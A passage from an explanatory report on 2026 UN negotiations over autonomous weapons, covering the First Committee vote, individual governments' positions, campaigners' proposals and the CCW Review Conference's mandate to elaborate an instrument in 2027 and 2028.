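Removing traceability from the text makes this problem worse, because a duty to keep usable records would have given investigators something to ask for. Turkey also said that nothing in the report should require governments to share source code, proprietary technology or training data, and that each state conducts its own legal reviews. The chair's summary mentions measures on responsibility and accountability but no outside inspections.

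### The October vote and the governments' reasons

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

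Fewer governments appear to support a treaty when they have to commit to one in their own statements. The counts below come mostly from campaigners and measure different things.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 40 | New international law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons |
| September 2025 | 42 | Moving towards negotiations under the CCW on the basis of the draft text |
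| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 CCW members | Moving to negotiations on the basis of the draft text |
| September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW members | Moving to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | The First Committee's resolution |
| November 2026 | More than 95 | A treaty, in statements during the Review Conference |

The August figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026). By September, supporters made up about 55 per cent of the CCW's members. That would be enough to win a vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the majority has no formal effect.

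Russia has made the fullest case against new rules. It told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, two armies could both claim human control even if one approves every attack and the other only chooses an area.

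The United States also opposes a binding agreement for now. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) attributes this to the country's wish, shared by Russia and other leading developers, for more freedom to build such weapons. A treaty could also prohibit weapons that the Pentagon's directive permits after a review. In November, American diplomats nevertheless looked for a text that everyone could accept, while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, according to negotiators cited in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian.

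Israel has opposed negotiations since at least 2021. Human Rights Watch, a critic of the blocking states' position, then linked the resistance of Israel and the others to their heavy investment in military AI. Israel did not give this explanation itself.

China's position is less clear. In 2021 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and in September 2026 it said it favoured developing rules within the CCW. Antena 3 lists it among the states willing to consider a new protocol, a month after it abstained in New York. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told The Straits Times that China maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A ban on use alone would allow China to build and stockpile the weapons in case its rivals did the same.

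Britain welcomed the elements and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support". It wants the work to stay in the CCW and be based on humanitarian law and on military and technical expertise. Antena 3 places Britain among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but the same article says European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. In its September statement, Britain did not say whether its own forces might let software choose targets.

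Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. This is close to the ICRC's position. Both organisations think existing law leaves too much to each army's interpretation. A rule against targeting people would be simpler to apply than a case-by-case judgment about whether a drone can recognise surrender.

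### The November conference

Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a news aggregator's account written before the talks ended, the United States wanted any negotiations to last five years, and France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

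On the first morning, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which kept the conference from adopting an agenda. Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, moved the discussions behind closed doors. Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. On the Thursday, Russian delegates demanded further changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The procedural dispute also stopped the conference from reviewing how states were applying the CCW's existing protocols.

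The members reached agreement shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Thoni said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The mandate instead requires the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The instrument is to cover how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, how states should implement it, and other possible measures.

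The word "elaborate" was already in the weak 2021 mandate, but it applied only to possible measures. The new mandate commits the members to producing an instrument, which is some progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity to start treaty negotiations immediately.

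The members postponed the decision on the instrument's legal force. In 2028 the experts are to recommend what form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Any member can object to the content, the recommendation or the adoption of a protocol. Even an adopted protocol would bind only the states that agreed to join it.

Stop Killer Robots has identified the General Assembly as another place to start negotiations, where a majority could proceed without Russian or American consent. States have used processes outside the CCW before, to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty made this way could contain the ICRC's bans, but the countries most likely to build the weapons could decline to join. Those countries do take part in the CCW talks, where each can veto the text.
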